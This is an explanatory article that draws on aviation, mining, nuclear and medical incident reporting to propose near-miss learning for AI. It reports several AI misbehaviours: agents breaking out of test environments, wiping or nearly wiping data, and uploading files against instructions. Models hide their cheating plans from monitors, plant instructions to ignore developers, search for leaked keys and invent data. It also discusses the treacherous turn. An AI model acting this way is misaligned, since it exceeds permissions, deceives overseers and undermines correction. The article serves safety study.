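# Incident reporting and near-miss learning as models for AI safety

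## Why safety engineers study near misses

Incident reporting means systematically collecting accounts of things that went wrong, or nearly did, so that the people who run a risky activity can prevent a repeat. Airlines, nuclear plants, railways and hospitals have done this for decades, but interest in doing it for artificial intelligence (AI) is more recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine American industries with established schemes to see which features might suit AI. Many such schemes also collect near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The arguments for and against studying near misses developed in manufacturing, mining and aviation.

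### TWA flight 514

On December 1, 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport diverted to Dulles, west of the city, because of bad weather. When the aircraft was at 7,000 feet and 44 nautical miles from the airport, the air traffic controller cleared the crew for the approach. The captain took this to mean that they could go straight down to 1,800 feet. The side view on the approach chart showed 1,800 feet but covered only the last six miles, while the overhead view showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for the hills still ahead. On the way down, the captain noticed the higher figure, discussed it with the crew and decided that it did not apply to them. The aircraft sank a little below 1,800 feet in turbulence and struck Mount Weather, killing all 92 people on board.

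The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found no fault in the aircraft. In its 1975 report, it gave the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause and traced that decision to unclear procedures. The pilots believed that a controller with radar would not clear them until they were past all obstacles, while the controller believed that the pilots were responsible for avoiding the ground.

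Six weeks earlier, another crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) identifies the airline as United in *Boeing 727-231*. The crew realised their mistake when they checked the chart after landing, and reported it through an anonymous company programme. United contacted the Dulles tower and understood from the tower that controllers would in future issue this clearance closer to the airport, about 30 miles out. It also went over the approach with several of its pilots, who all read the chart correctly. United therefore decided to make no recommendation to the FAA. It sent its own crews a notice, which TWA's pilots never saw.

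NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential national scheme, since shortly after the crash. Its anniversary bulletin, *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), says that United notified the FAA, while the FAA's own history says the report stayed inside the airline. The NTSB's record accounts for both versions, because it shows that one control tower heard about the event but nobody passed the lesson to other airlines.

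Safety engineers would call the ambiguous clearance and the incomplete side view a *hazard*, a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet led to any event. United's descent was a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. An *incident* is an event that caused harm, although some definitions, such as Wei and Heim's, also include near misses. People in aviation usually call unintended harm as serious as TWA's an *accident* and often use "incident" for anything milder.

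The Dulles record contains examples of both luck and safeguards. The United crew was lucky to avoid a crash, because it flew at 1,800 feet over land that rose almost as high and nothing stopped it. About half an hour before the TWA crash, a third crew received a similar clearance and was unsure about it. A pilot provided the safeguard by asking the controller for the minimum altitude. The controller supplied it and offered a radar-guided approach.

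Near misses also have a practical advantage as evidence because they are frequent and, as NASA ASRS's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* points out, the crews survive and can explain what happened. United's captain could tell investigators that he had looked at the side view and overlooked the other altitude, whereas the NTSB had to infer much the same about the TWA crew from a cockpit recording.

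### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that small events predict large ones predates the crash. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* that of every 330 workplace accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers have long drawn these figures as a triangle.

*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) separates two claims that people have drawn from the triangle, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the ratio of small events to large ones is stable, so a count of small events would help estimate the number of large ones. The second is that small and large events share causes, so fixing the cause of a minor injury may also prevent a death.

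Heinrich's ratio is poorly documented. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, compared the book's four editions and found no trace of the underlying data. In the first edition, all 330 accidents "have the same cause". Later editions dropped that phrase, and by the third the accidents were of the same kind and involved the same person, with no explanation for the change. The fourth edition mentions a study of over 5,000 cases. At Heinrich's ratio, more than 4,500 of those would be accidents that hurt nobody, which companies of the 1920s rarely recorded. Heinrich also defined "major injury" as any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, which is milder than most readers assume. His triangle therefore had no separate tier for deaths.

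Later figures do not fit a fixed ratio. Manuele cites US insurance data in which the frequency of workplace injury claims fell 54.7% between 1991 and 2008. Between 1999 and 2003, claims above $50,000 declined only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000. The ratio also differs between groups doing related work. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a textbook chapter, reports that American railways' own workers suffered 119 deaths and 33,738 injuries from 1997 to 2000, or one death for every 284 injuries. Contractors suffered 31 deaths and 1,466 injuries, or one death for every 47 injuries. Contractors may do more dangerous work, or they may be less willing to report an injury, and the counts cannot separate the two explanations.

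The best statistical test comes from mining. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) used records from 27,466 US mines for 2000 to 2012, a period with 772 deaths, to test whether a mine's less serious events in one year predicted a fatal event there the next year. Large mines have more events of every kind, so the researchers ran the analysis with and without adjusting for hours worked.

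| One more of these in a year | Chance of a fatal event next year | Same, adjusted for hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 times as high | 37% higher |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 10% higher | about 1% higher, not significant |
| Injury needing only medical treatment | 19% higher | about 1% higher, not significant |
| Near miss | 8% higher | 2% higher |

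Near misses therefore provide some information about deaths, but each one provides very little. The adjustment may hide part of a real effect, since longer hours produce more minor events as well as more deaths, and Moore and colleagues treat the two columns as upper and lower bounds. Before adjustment, treatment-only injuries predict deaths better than the more serious lost-day injuries, so the figures do not form a clean triangle. A clean triangle appeared only when the researchers sorted mines by lost or restricted working days, either in total or on average per injury, so its shape depends on how the analyst defines severity.

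The evidence on shared causes is mixed. In the same mining data, roof falls accounted for 73% of near misses but 9% of deaths. Powered haulage, which includes trucks and conveyors, accounted for 29% of deaths but 0.4% of near misses. A safety manager who addressed near misses in order of frequency would reach the leading cause of death almost last. Part of this gap comes from the reporting requirements, though. US rules require mines to report an unplanned roof fall even if it hurts nobody, but the list of reportable events that Yorio and Moore reproduce has no entry for a truck that narrowly misses a miner.

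Their review of earlier work found one study in which mild and severe events had distinct causes and another in which the causes matched. The textbook chapter also describes Wright's analysis of confidential reports from Scottish railway staff. Technical faults accounted for 21% of the causes of near misses but only 1% of the causes of unsafe acts, such as a driver breaking a braking rule. Organisational and managerial problems accounted for 30% and 54% respectively. Wright compared two kinds of harmless event, so the result is only indirect evidence about accidents.

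A small calculation shows why the question of causes matters more than the ratio. Suppose a factory expects 300 events next year of a kind that usually hurt nobody. Of these, 290 have causes that can never kill, and ten have a cause that kills one time in ten. The expected number of deaths is

290 × 0 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.

Removing the 290 would cut the factory's count by 97% but still leave one expected death, while removing the ten would cut the count by only 3% and reduce expected deaths to zero. A manager whose bonus depends on the count therefore has an incentive to remove the 290 rather than the ten.

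### What a single near miss can teach

These problems undermine the use of near misses as a statistical gauge of how close the next disaster is, but a single event can still show which safeguard failed and which one held. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* gives as its first reason for collecting reports of near misses that they help explain why accidents do not happen. A careful reading of the United report in October 1974 would have shown that a trained crew could misread the clearance and that nothing in the cockpit or the tower would catch the error.

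Manuele thinks the causes of rare, severe events seldom appear in data on frequent ones, but he makes an exception for events that involve a large source of energy, such as moving vehicles or live electrical contacts. In practice, this means sorting near misses by the worst harm they could plausibly have caused.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and then feel safer. In their account, a near miss can lower felt risk without changing calculated risk. In one of their experiments, all participants received the same data on failures, but those who were also told about earlier near misses took more risk.

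A later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin suggests that people's response to a near miss depends largely on how they interpret it. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the next danger. Seeing the same event as a disaster that almost happened has the opposite effect.

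Airlines also overlook some near misses, although they probably take them more seriously than any other industry. Peter Madsen, who studied airlines' records with Dillon and Tinsley, found that they improved safety after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), near misses led to changes only where the signs of major risk were obvious. The near miss that United reviewed in 1974 looks like an early example of one where they were not obvious. Several pilots read the chart correctly, the crew had landed safely, and the airline concluded that a reminder was enough.

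### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains accidents without relying on Heinrich's triangle. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe while it stays within certain constraints, such as that no aircraft descends below the minimum altitude for the ground beneath it. An accident happens when nothing enforces the constraint, which can occur even when every part works, as it did at Mount Weather.

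Leveson uses "controller" to mean anything that acts to keep a process within its constraints, such as a pilot, a piece of software, a company or a regulator. Every controller relies on a process model, which represents the state of whatever it controls. It chooses actions based on this model and uses feedback to keep the model accurate. When the model no longer matches the actual state, the controller can do something dangerous that is sensible given its model. It may omit a necessary action, take a harmful one, act too early or too late, or stop too soon or carry on too long.

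The Dulles controller gave no altitude limit because he believed the flight was navigating for itself, and the pilots did not ask for one because they believed they were under radar protection. Feedback came too late to correct either belief. Rain on the radar screen obscured the aircraft's altitude, and by the time the controller read 2,000 feet and called the crew, they had crashed. The FAA addressed these failures by requiring controllers to include altitude limits in such clearances, adding an alert to the radar system, and ordering airlines to fit a device that warns pilots of approaching ground.

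Controllers can also supervise other controllers. The FAA supervised the rules that the tower followed, and its process model was wrong. FAA witnesses testified that they knew of no possible misunderstanding about the phrase "cleared for the approach", but NTSB investigators found that both TWA and the US Air Force had told the agency about that problem. The FAA had the reports but lacked a way to turn them into a rule change.

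Leveson gives that job to a *safety information system*, an organisation's arrangements for collecting, analysing and passing on safety reports. Each function can fail on its own. United collected the October report promptly, but it misjudged how widespread the problem was and passed the lesson only to its own crews.

### The loop at an AI developer

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent, a program built on a language model that writes and runs software on customers' machines. One constraint is that it must not destroy data that nobody asked it to touch. Wei and Heim list a case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. The developer's staff are the controller, and they can retrain the agent, narrow its permissions, monitor it or withdraw it. Their process model comes largely from tests before release, in which, say, the agent always asked before deleting anything.

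Then, at one customer's site, the agent tries to wipe a live database without asking, and an access rule blocks it. The loop can break at the start if nobody notices the attempt. The log is on the customer's machine, and the agent's summary may leave the attempt out. An engineer who does notice may have no way to tell the developer and no reason to bother, since nothing was lost. Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to be scattered along the supply chain in this way.

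When a report does arrive, the developer must analyse it, and can repeat United's mistake by closing the case as a fluke because the access rule worked and a few attempts to reproduce the behaviour failed. Suppose the staff instead find that the agent skips the question whenever a task runs long, and they retrain it. The new version may behave differently in other respects, so the old test results no longer describe it and the developer needs new feedback to update its process model. The last step, which failed in 1974, is to warn other customers, and rival developers whose agents may share the flaw, before their own access rules fail.

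A serious objection to relying heavily on this loop is that the worst outcomes people fear from AI may have no ordinary precursors. A system disposed to overpower its overseers would have reason to behave well until it could succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this possibility the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). The system's record would be clean until it acted, and people might not get a second chance. Manuele's point about rare and severe industrial accidents is a milder version of the same worry.

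The best reply is that a precursor only has to involve a safeguard that the catastrophe would also need to get past. An agent that gets around its monitoring to finish a trivial task shows that the monitoring can fail. With Leveson's method, engineers also do not have to wait for events. They can start from a constraint, list the ways in which control over it could fail, and stage those situations. Wei and Heim mention tests that have already shown AI systems to be capable of blackmail and deception, and a developer can study such results much as an airline studies a near miss. This reply is weakest for a system that behaves differently when it can tell a test from a real opportunity. Staged tests and a clean record would be weak evidence that such a system is safe, so developers would need other evidence, for example from a way to inspect what the system is computing.

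## Confidential reporting and protection from blame

An organisation can learn from a near miss only if somebody reports it, and the person who knows most about it is often the one who made the mistake. To encourage that person to come forward, the American aviation system sends reports to an agency that cannot punish anyone and limits what the regulator may do to people who file them. Several proposals for AI follow this model.

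### One report's route through NASA

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who holds a commercial pilot's licence, describes filing such a report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. On a flight in California, Accascina flew through a corner of the tightly controlled airspace around a busy airport. The controller had told Accascina to stay out, but another radio call drowned out part of the message, and Accascina heard it as permission to enter. The incident had no consequences, but entering without permission breaks a federal rule, and the FAA can fine a pilot or suspend their licence.

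Accascina reported the mistake to NASA's ASRS, which accepts reports from anyone. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026. Private and other general aviation pilots sent 1,418, flight attendants sent 1,302, and controllers, mechanics and dispatchers sent roughly 250 each. ASRS now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received more than 2.3 million since 1976.

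The FAA started the programme in 1975 but within months asked NASA to collect the reports. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency judged that people would share more information if a different agency received and analysed the raw reports. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the reports, and NASA promises not to hand them over. NASA also forbids its analysts, who include retired controllers and active and retired pilots, from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

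NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA processes reports. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They group reports of the same event, choose which ones to analyse in full, and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then *de-identifies* the report by removing whatever would reveal who filed it or whom it concerns. The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It later destroys the original report.

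When a report points to a fixable hazard, the analysts send an alert to whoever has the authority to fix it, but NASA cannot order a repair. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA issued 36 alerts in February 2026, about one for every 250 reports. It also puts selected reports in a public database and prints excerpts in *CALLBACK*, a monthly bulletin that receives over 1.5 million reads a year. Both are available to pilots at any airline, unlike United's 1974 notice.

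According to an older InvestigateWest article, analysts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fully processed only about 20% of reports, and the director at the time, Linda Connell, said that funding had been flat since 1997. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. In 2025 the Air Charter Safety Foundation saw reports to its own programme fall and could not tell whether flying had become safer or employees had stopped reporting (AIN, 2025). ASRS was receiving about 11,000 reports a month that year, which made the second explanation more likely.

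### The waiver of penalty

A pilot in Accascina's position has two protections. Federal rules forbid the FAA to use the report in an enforcement action. And if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, for instance from the controller, it may still record a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence;
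- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years; and
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

The stamped strip proves that the report was filed. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached.

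Lawyers have long debated how much the system owes to this waiver. Eisenbraun, in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, asked whether immunity was "the vital provision". A rough calculation helps here. Let p be the chance that the FAA hears of the violation from another source, and L the number of days for which it would suspend the licence. Filing then saves the pilot an expected

p × L

days of lost flying. With a one-in-five chance and a 60-day suspension, that comes to 12 days, in return for filling in a form. Filing does not raise p, because the FAA never sees the report. But if p were close to zero the waiver would be worth almost nothing, so its value depends on radar, controllers and other witnesses who might reveal the mistake anyway.

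A reporting scheme also needs more than a neutral recipient. Wei and Heim describe a similar scheme that NASA also runs for American railways. Only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Railway workers can use the scheme only if their employer has joined, while pilots can report to NASA without anyone's permission.

### Just culture

The waiver is an early example of a *just culture*, a policy that protects people who report honest mistakes but not those who act recklessly. The psychologist James Reason popularized the idea in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). Reason opposed a blanket amnesty because workers who see reckless colleagues go unpunished will stop taking the policy seriously. To separate error from recklessness, he suggested asking, among other things, whether the person knowingly broke a workable rule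 and whether they would pass a *substitution test*. In this test, which Reason credited to Neil Johnston, a manager imagines someone with the same training and experience in the same situation. If that person might well have made the same mistake, punishing the worker who made it will not prevent others from repeating it.

The Dulles approach shows how hard the test can be to apply. Two crews made the same mistake, which suggests that the procedure was at fault, but the pilots with whom United later reviewed the approach did not make that mistake. They were on the ground and knew that someone had a question about the chart.

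Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, makes a more general version of this complaint in *Just Culture* (2007). He argues that people attribute recklessness to an action afterwards, usually when they know how things turned out, rather than discovering it in the action itself. On this view, where an organisation draws the line matters less than who has the authority to draw it, whether that person understands the work, and whether prosecutors can obtain the safety reports.

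Both ideas change when the actor is an AI model. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models used an internal software repository to pass requests and answers between training runs that engineers had meant to keep separate. An investigator can actually run Reason's substitution test on this case, by placing the same model and several others in a copy of the situation hundreds of times. If most of them use the repository, the main fault is that someone left it open. The investigator can then apply the test in its usual form to the engineer, by asking whether a colleague with the same deadline would have left it open too.

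Models, like pilots, can become less informative when they are punished for what they disclose. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment that penalised a model during training whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing the plan down. Developers therefore have a reason to treat a model's reasoning somewhat as the FAA treats an ASRS report, and to avoid training against what it reveals. The need is growing, as Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluations of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour.

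Dekker's question about who has the authority to draw the line is pressing for the employee who notices the problem. OpenAI lets any employee flag a case, and those who are overruled can appeal to senior leadership, so the company draws the line at every stage. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as an example of misconduct. An engineer who reported a near miss to an outside exchange without permission might therefore violate the policy, a problem that an airline pilot who reports to NASA does not face.

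### Nuclear plants and hospitals

Wei and Heim compared nine industries and found that a single reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because the two goals need opposite designs. People speak more openly when a report cannot hurt them, but the public can hold a company to account only if it knows what the company did. The United States handles this in nuclear power with two reporting channels.

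After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants and circulates accounts of events among them. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other utilities, give their findings to the plant's executives but not to the public. Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the utilities accepted this scrutiny because another serious accident at any plant could have ruined them all. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plants to report a defined list of events, the most urgent within an hour, and publishes the reports. The list includes some failures of safety equipment that hurt nobody.

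Confidential and public reporting came into conflict when a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to release reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had given the agency voluntarily. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold them. Withholding them is easier to accept when a separate public record exists. If INPO's reports were the only ones, people living near a plant would have to trust the utilities' own account of it.

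Hospitals also borrowed from aviation, with disappointing results. They do collect near misses. In a study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. But staff leave out most of the events that do hurt patients. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen et al., 2011) examined 795 patient records from three American hospitals. Reviewers who searched the records for warning signs found 354 harmful events, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four. The inspector general of the US health department estimated in 2012 that hospital reporting systems captured about 14% of the harm suffered by Medicare patients. Staff often had not thought of the events as something to report.

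Lack of feedback also discourages people from reporting. In *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting* (Evans et al., 2006), a survey of Australian doctors and nurses, both groups named it as a barrier more often than any other, at 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses. *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies and found some changes to local procedures but little evidence of better outcomes for patients. Hospitals had collected large numbers of reports without building enough capacity to investigate them and tell staff what had changed. An AI developer that adds a "report a problem" button without building that capacity should expect the same result.

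### Proposals for AI

In 2023, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties proposed that developers and users of AI systems share near misses through a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive scheme like aviation's. Public lists of AI incidents relied on media reports, which come too late to prevent the harm they describe.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, asked Congress to fund a national reporting hub at an estimated $10–25 million a year, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST writes technical standards and does not regulate AI companies, so it could collect reports as NASA does for aviation, without being the industry's regulator. People filing reports could reveal their identity to the hub's staff alone, and employees would gain legal protection against retaliation.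 To encourage reporting, the hub could give contributors earlier or fuller access to the data. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) went further and proposed that developers receive safety information from their rivals only if they contribute their own. Independent experts would also see this information, but commercially sensitive details of how developers build their models would go only to governments.

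The industry has meanwhile built something closer to INPO. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements but gives no examples. It wants companies to report clearly defined incidents formally to authorities, but thinks voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part triggers a legal duty to report. This arrangement resembles the nuclear one, except that the public channel for AI is much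 less developed.

A broader plan appeared in August 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments and into other companies' systems. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, drafted rules for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report any AI system that enters another party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. The deadlines are:

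| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Tell customers about a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | 4 business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

The draft does not use Reason's distinction between error and recklessness, at least to decide what members must report: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company would still have to report an incident even if its agent had mistaken a real network for a simulation.

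SAFE's backers cite ASRS as their model but describe it loosely. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that investigators in NASA's system can use an aircraft's flight recorder, and he compared the recorder to the *harness*, the software that surrounds an agent and can monitor everything it does. The Linux Foundation, which hosts the draft, describes ASRS in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) as a system for analysing flight accidents. ASRS works from what people write and say, and it sends accident reports to the NTSB without protection. SAFE would combine confidential reporting with accident investigation, which aviation keeps separate. Logs are valuable because they do not depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but they can contain customers' data and passwords, and they are much harder to de-identify than a pilot's paragraph about a radio call.

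The small number of leading developers also makes anonymity harder to protect. An airline pilot's report in February 2026 was one of several thousand that month, but a report about an unreleased model with an unusual training setup might reveal which of half a dozen companies it came from, even after analysts removed the names.

### When the reporter is a company

Accascina likes the comparison with ASRS but thinks SAFE lacks the most important part of ASRS, a public intermediary with no commercial interest. Companies and other participants would run the exchange, with governments as "non-controlling observers". Accascina also worries that the lessons will reach only members, while everyone else who builds with AI repeats the mistakes. Cybersecurity Dive notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the alliance, so these two very important developers might not contribute at all.

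In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores raised what may be a harder problem. Pilots file reports partly to gain limited personal immunity, which lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies after a run of containment failures. Flores also pointed out that controllers can see an aircraft without anyone's report, while the public often learns what an AI agent did only when its developer chooses to disclose it. This makes p small in the earlier calculation, so a waiver is worth little to a company, while a report that readers can trace to it may seriously damage its reputation and lead to lawsuits. Wei and Heim add that competition discourages AI developers from sharing technical details, and that the labour unions that help run some of the FAA's other programmes barely exist in AI.

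Aviation offers a precedent for protecting companies. Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that discovers its own inadvertent violation can avoid a fine if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out, provides full details, stops the violation and makes a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. These terms are much stricter than those for pilots. The approach also requires a regulator with a penalty to waive, and there may be no penalty for harmless misbehaviour by an AI agent. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover the agent incidents OpenAI had just confirmed.

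In such cases, companies are more likely to fear a lawsuit. A *safe harbour*, a legal promise that a report made in good faith will not be used against the reporter, could ease that fear without excusing the event itself. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 does something similar for hospitals. It keeps reports to recognised patient safety organisations out of most lawsuits, but a patient's lawyer can still use the medical record. An AI law could likewise protect a developer's report while leaving the original logs available to courts.

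SAFE has no such protection, and its backers are relying on the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats. That habit developed mainly around attacks by outsiders, which are less embarrassing for a company than misbehaviour by its own product. Lawmakers who are unsure could pilot a safe harbour for a few years, limited to near misses with no outside victim, and let it lapse if the exchange failed to publish useful lessons. A sensible condition would be Accascina's rule that reports stay confidential and lessons become public, with narrow exceptions reviewed by someone other than the affected company.

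OpenAI instead publishes cases under its own name. It announced a disclosure process, together with six reports, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated September 16, 2026. Safety and alignment teams sort the cases that employees flag. As Fried and Sabin explain, OpenAI promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally ones involving other organisations, will take longer.

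Besides the message board, the first batch included an unreleased Astra-family model that put instructions to ignore developer messages in the summaries it kept of its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Another model searched public code for leaked access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and invented earnings data when it could not get the real figures. A group of agents uploaded a workbook to public hosting services despite instructions to use only local files.

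Disclosure lets other developers check their own models for misbehaviour they might not otherwise have heard of. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but those reports go to the authorities. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* also points out that misbehaviour without measurable harm fits none of the code's categories cleanly.

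The deadlines are less strict than they look because they cannot start until somebody notices the problem. OpenAI said the six reports covered behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, but the earliest incident dated from October 2025, which suggests it went unnoticed for about five months. OpenAI also decides which cases to publish. It had published 19 by October 16, 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Outsiders cannot calculate a rate from that number without knowing how many cases employees flagged and how much work the agents did.

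## Public registers of incidents and flaws

Public report collections much larger than OpenAI's cannot yield a rate either. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million reports a year about medical devices, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. Anyone can search the last ten years of reports in the agency's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, which it updates monthly.

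### Medical devices

Most of the duty to file falls on manufacturers. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* set out who must report what, and to whom:

| Who must report | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions likely to kill or seriously injure if repeated | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | FDA | FDA | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
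| Importers | FDA and manufacturer | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospitals and similar facilities | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer | No duty | 10 working days |

The malfunction column makes MAUDE partly a compulsory register of near misses. However, hospital staff are often the ones who see a device fail harmlessly, and hospitals have no duty to report such failures. The manufacturer has to report a failure only after learning that it happened.

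A MAUDE record has about 70 fields. They cover the device's model and batch, what went wrong, what happened to the patient, who reported it, whether the manufacturer examined the device, and any repair or recall. Two free-text fields hold the reporter's account and the manufacturer's comments. No field records how many times people have used the device.

In FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the agency warns readers not to use the reports to calculate rates, follow trends or compare devices. It gives four reasons: people report too few events, reports contain errors, nobody has verified that the device caused the event, and the agency does not know how often people use each device. Safety analysts call figures on use *exposure data*. The number of reports, N, depends on three things:

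N = E × h × r

Here E is the number of uses, h is the share of uses that go wrong, and r is the share of those failures that somebody reports. Suppose one glucose meter has 200 reports from 10 million uses and a rival has 20 from 100,000. If owners of both are equally likely to report a failure, the rival fails ten times as often per use, although it has a tenth as many reports.

These reports are even harder to interpret for AI devices. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 reports and a home glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. These products may be worse than others, more people may use them, or their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

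The categories were also unreliable. Manufacturers classed 91% of the reports as malfunctions and two as deaths, but neither death report contained any sign that the device was responsible. A heart scan analysis wrongly gave the all-clear to a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company reported an injury, then traced the mistake to a human analyst. A heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

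The AI reports often lacked details that might explain a failure. The date of the event was missing from 32% of them, compared with 21.9% of reports on devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 12.7%. None gave the location, which matters because a model that works well in one hospital may perform badly on another hospital's patients.

Some AI failures can't be detected from a single report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of a disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 have it. No single patient's outcome can show that the device is wrong, because an 80% chance allows for some healthy people. The error appears only when somebody compares all 100 predictions with the outcomes.

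Legal duties do not guarantee complete records either. For decades, the FDA let some medical device manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) reports that the agency announced the end of that programme in 2019 but continued to grant unpublished exemptions. Kenner describes a study in *The BMJ* which found that manufacturers had wrongly labelled 11% of the resulting summary reports as covering a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes research which found that 22.4% of reports on the riskiest class of device were filed late, compared with 6.9% for the least risky.

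Running such a register is fairly cheap. The FDA put the cost of its seven databases for drugs, devices and other products at about $37 million a year for roughly 6 million reports, or about $6 each. Investigating the reports properly would cost far more.

### Software flaws

Computer security has registers of flaws as well as of events. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted computers at military sites and universities. In response, the US Defense Department's research agency worked with Carnegie Mellon University to create the CERT Coordination Center, which studies security flaws and works with companies and government to deal with them. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, lists reporting to the center's public database of flaws as voluntary, with no legal protection for those who report.

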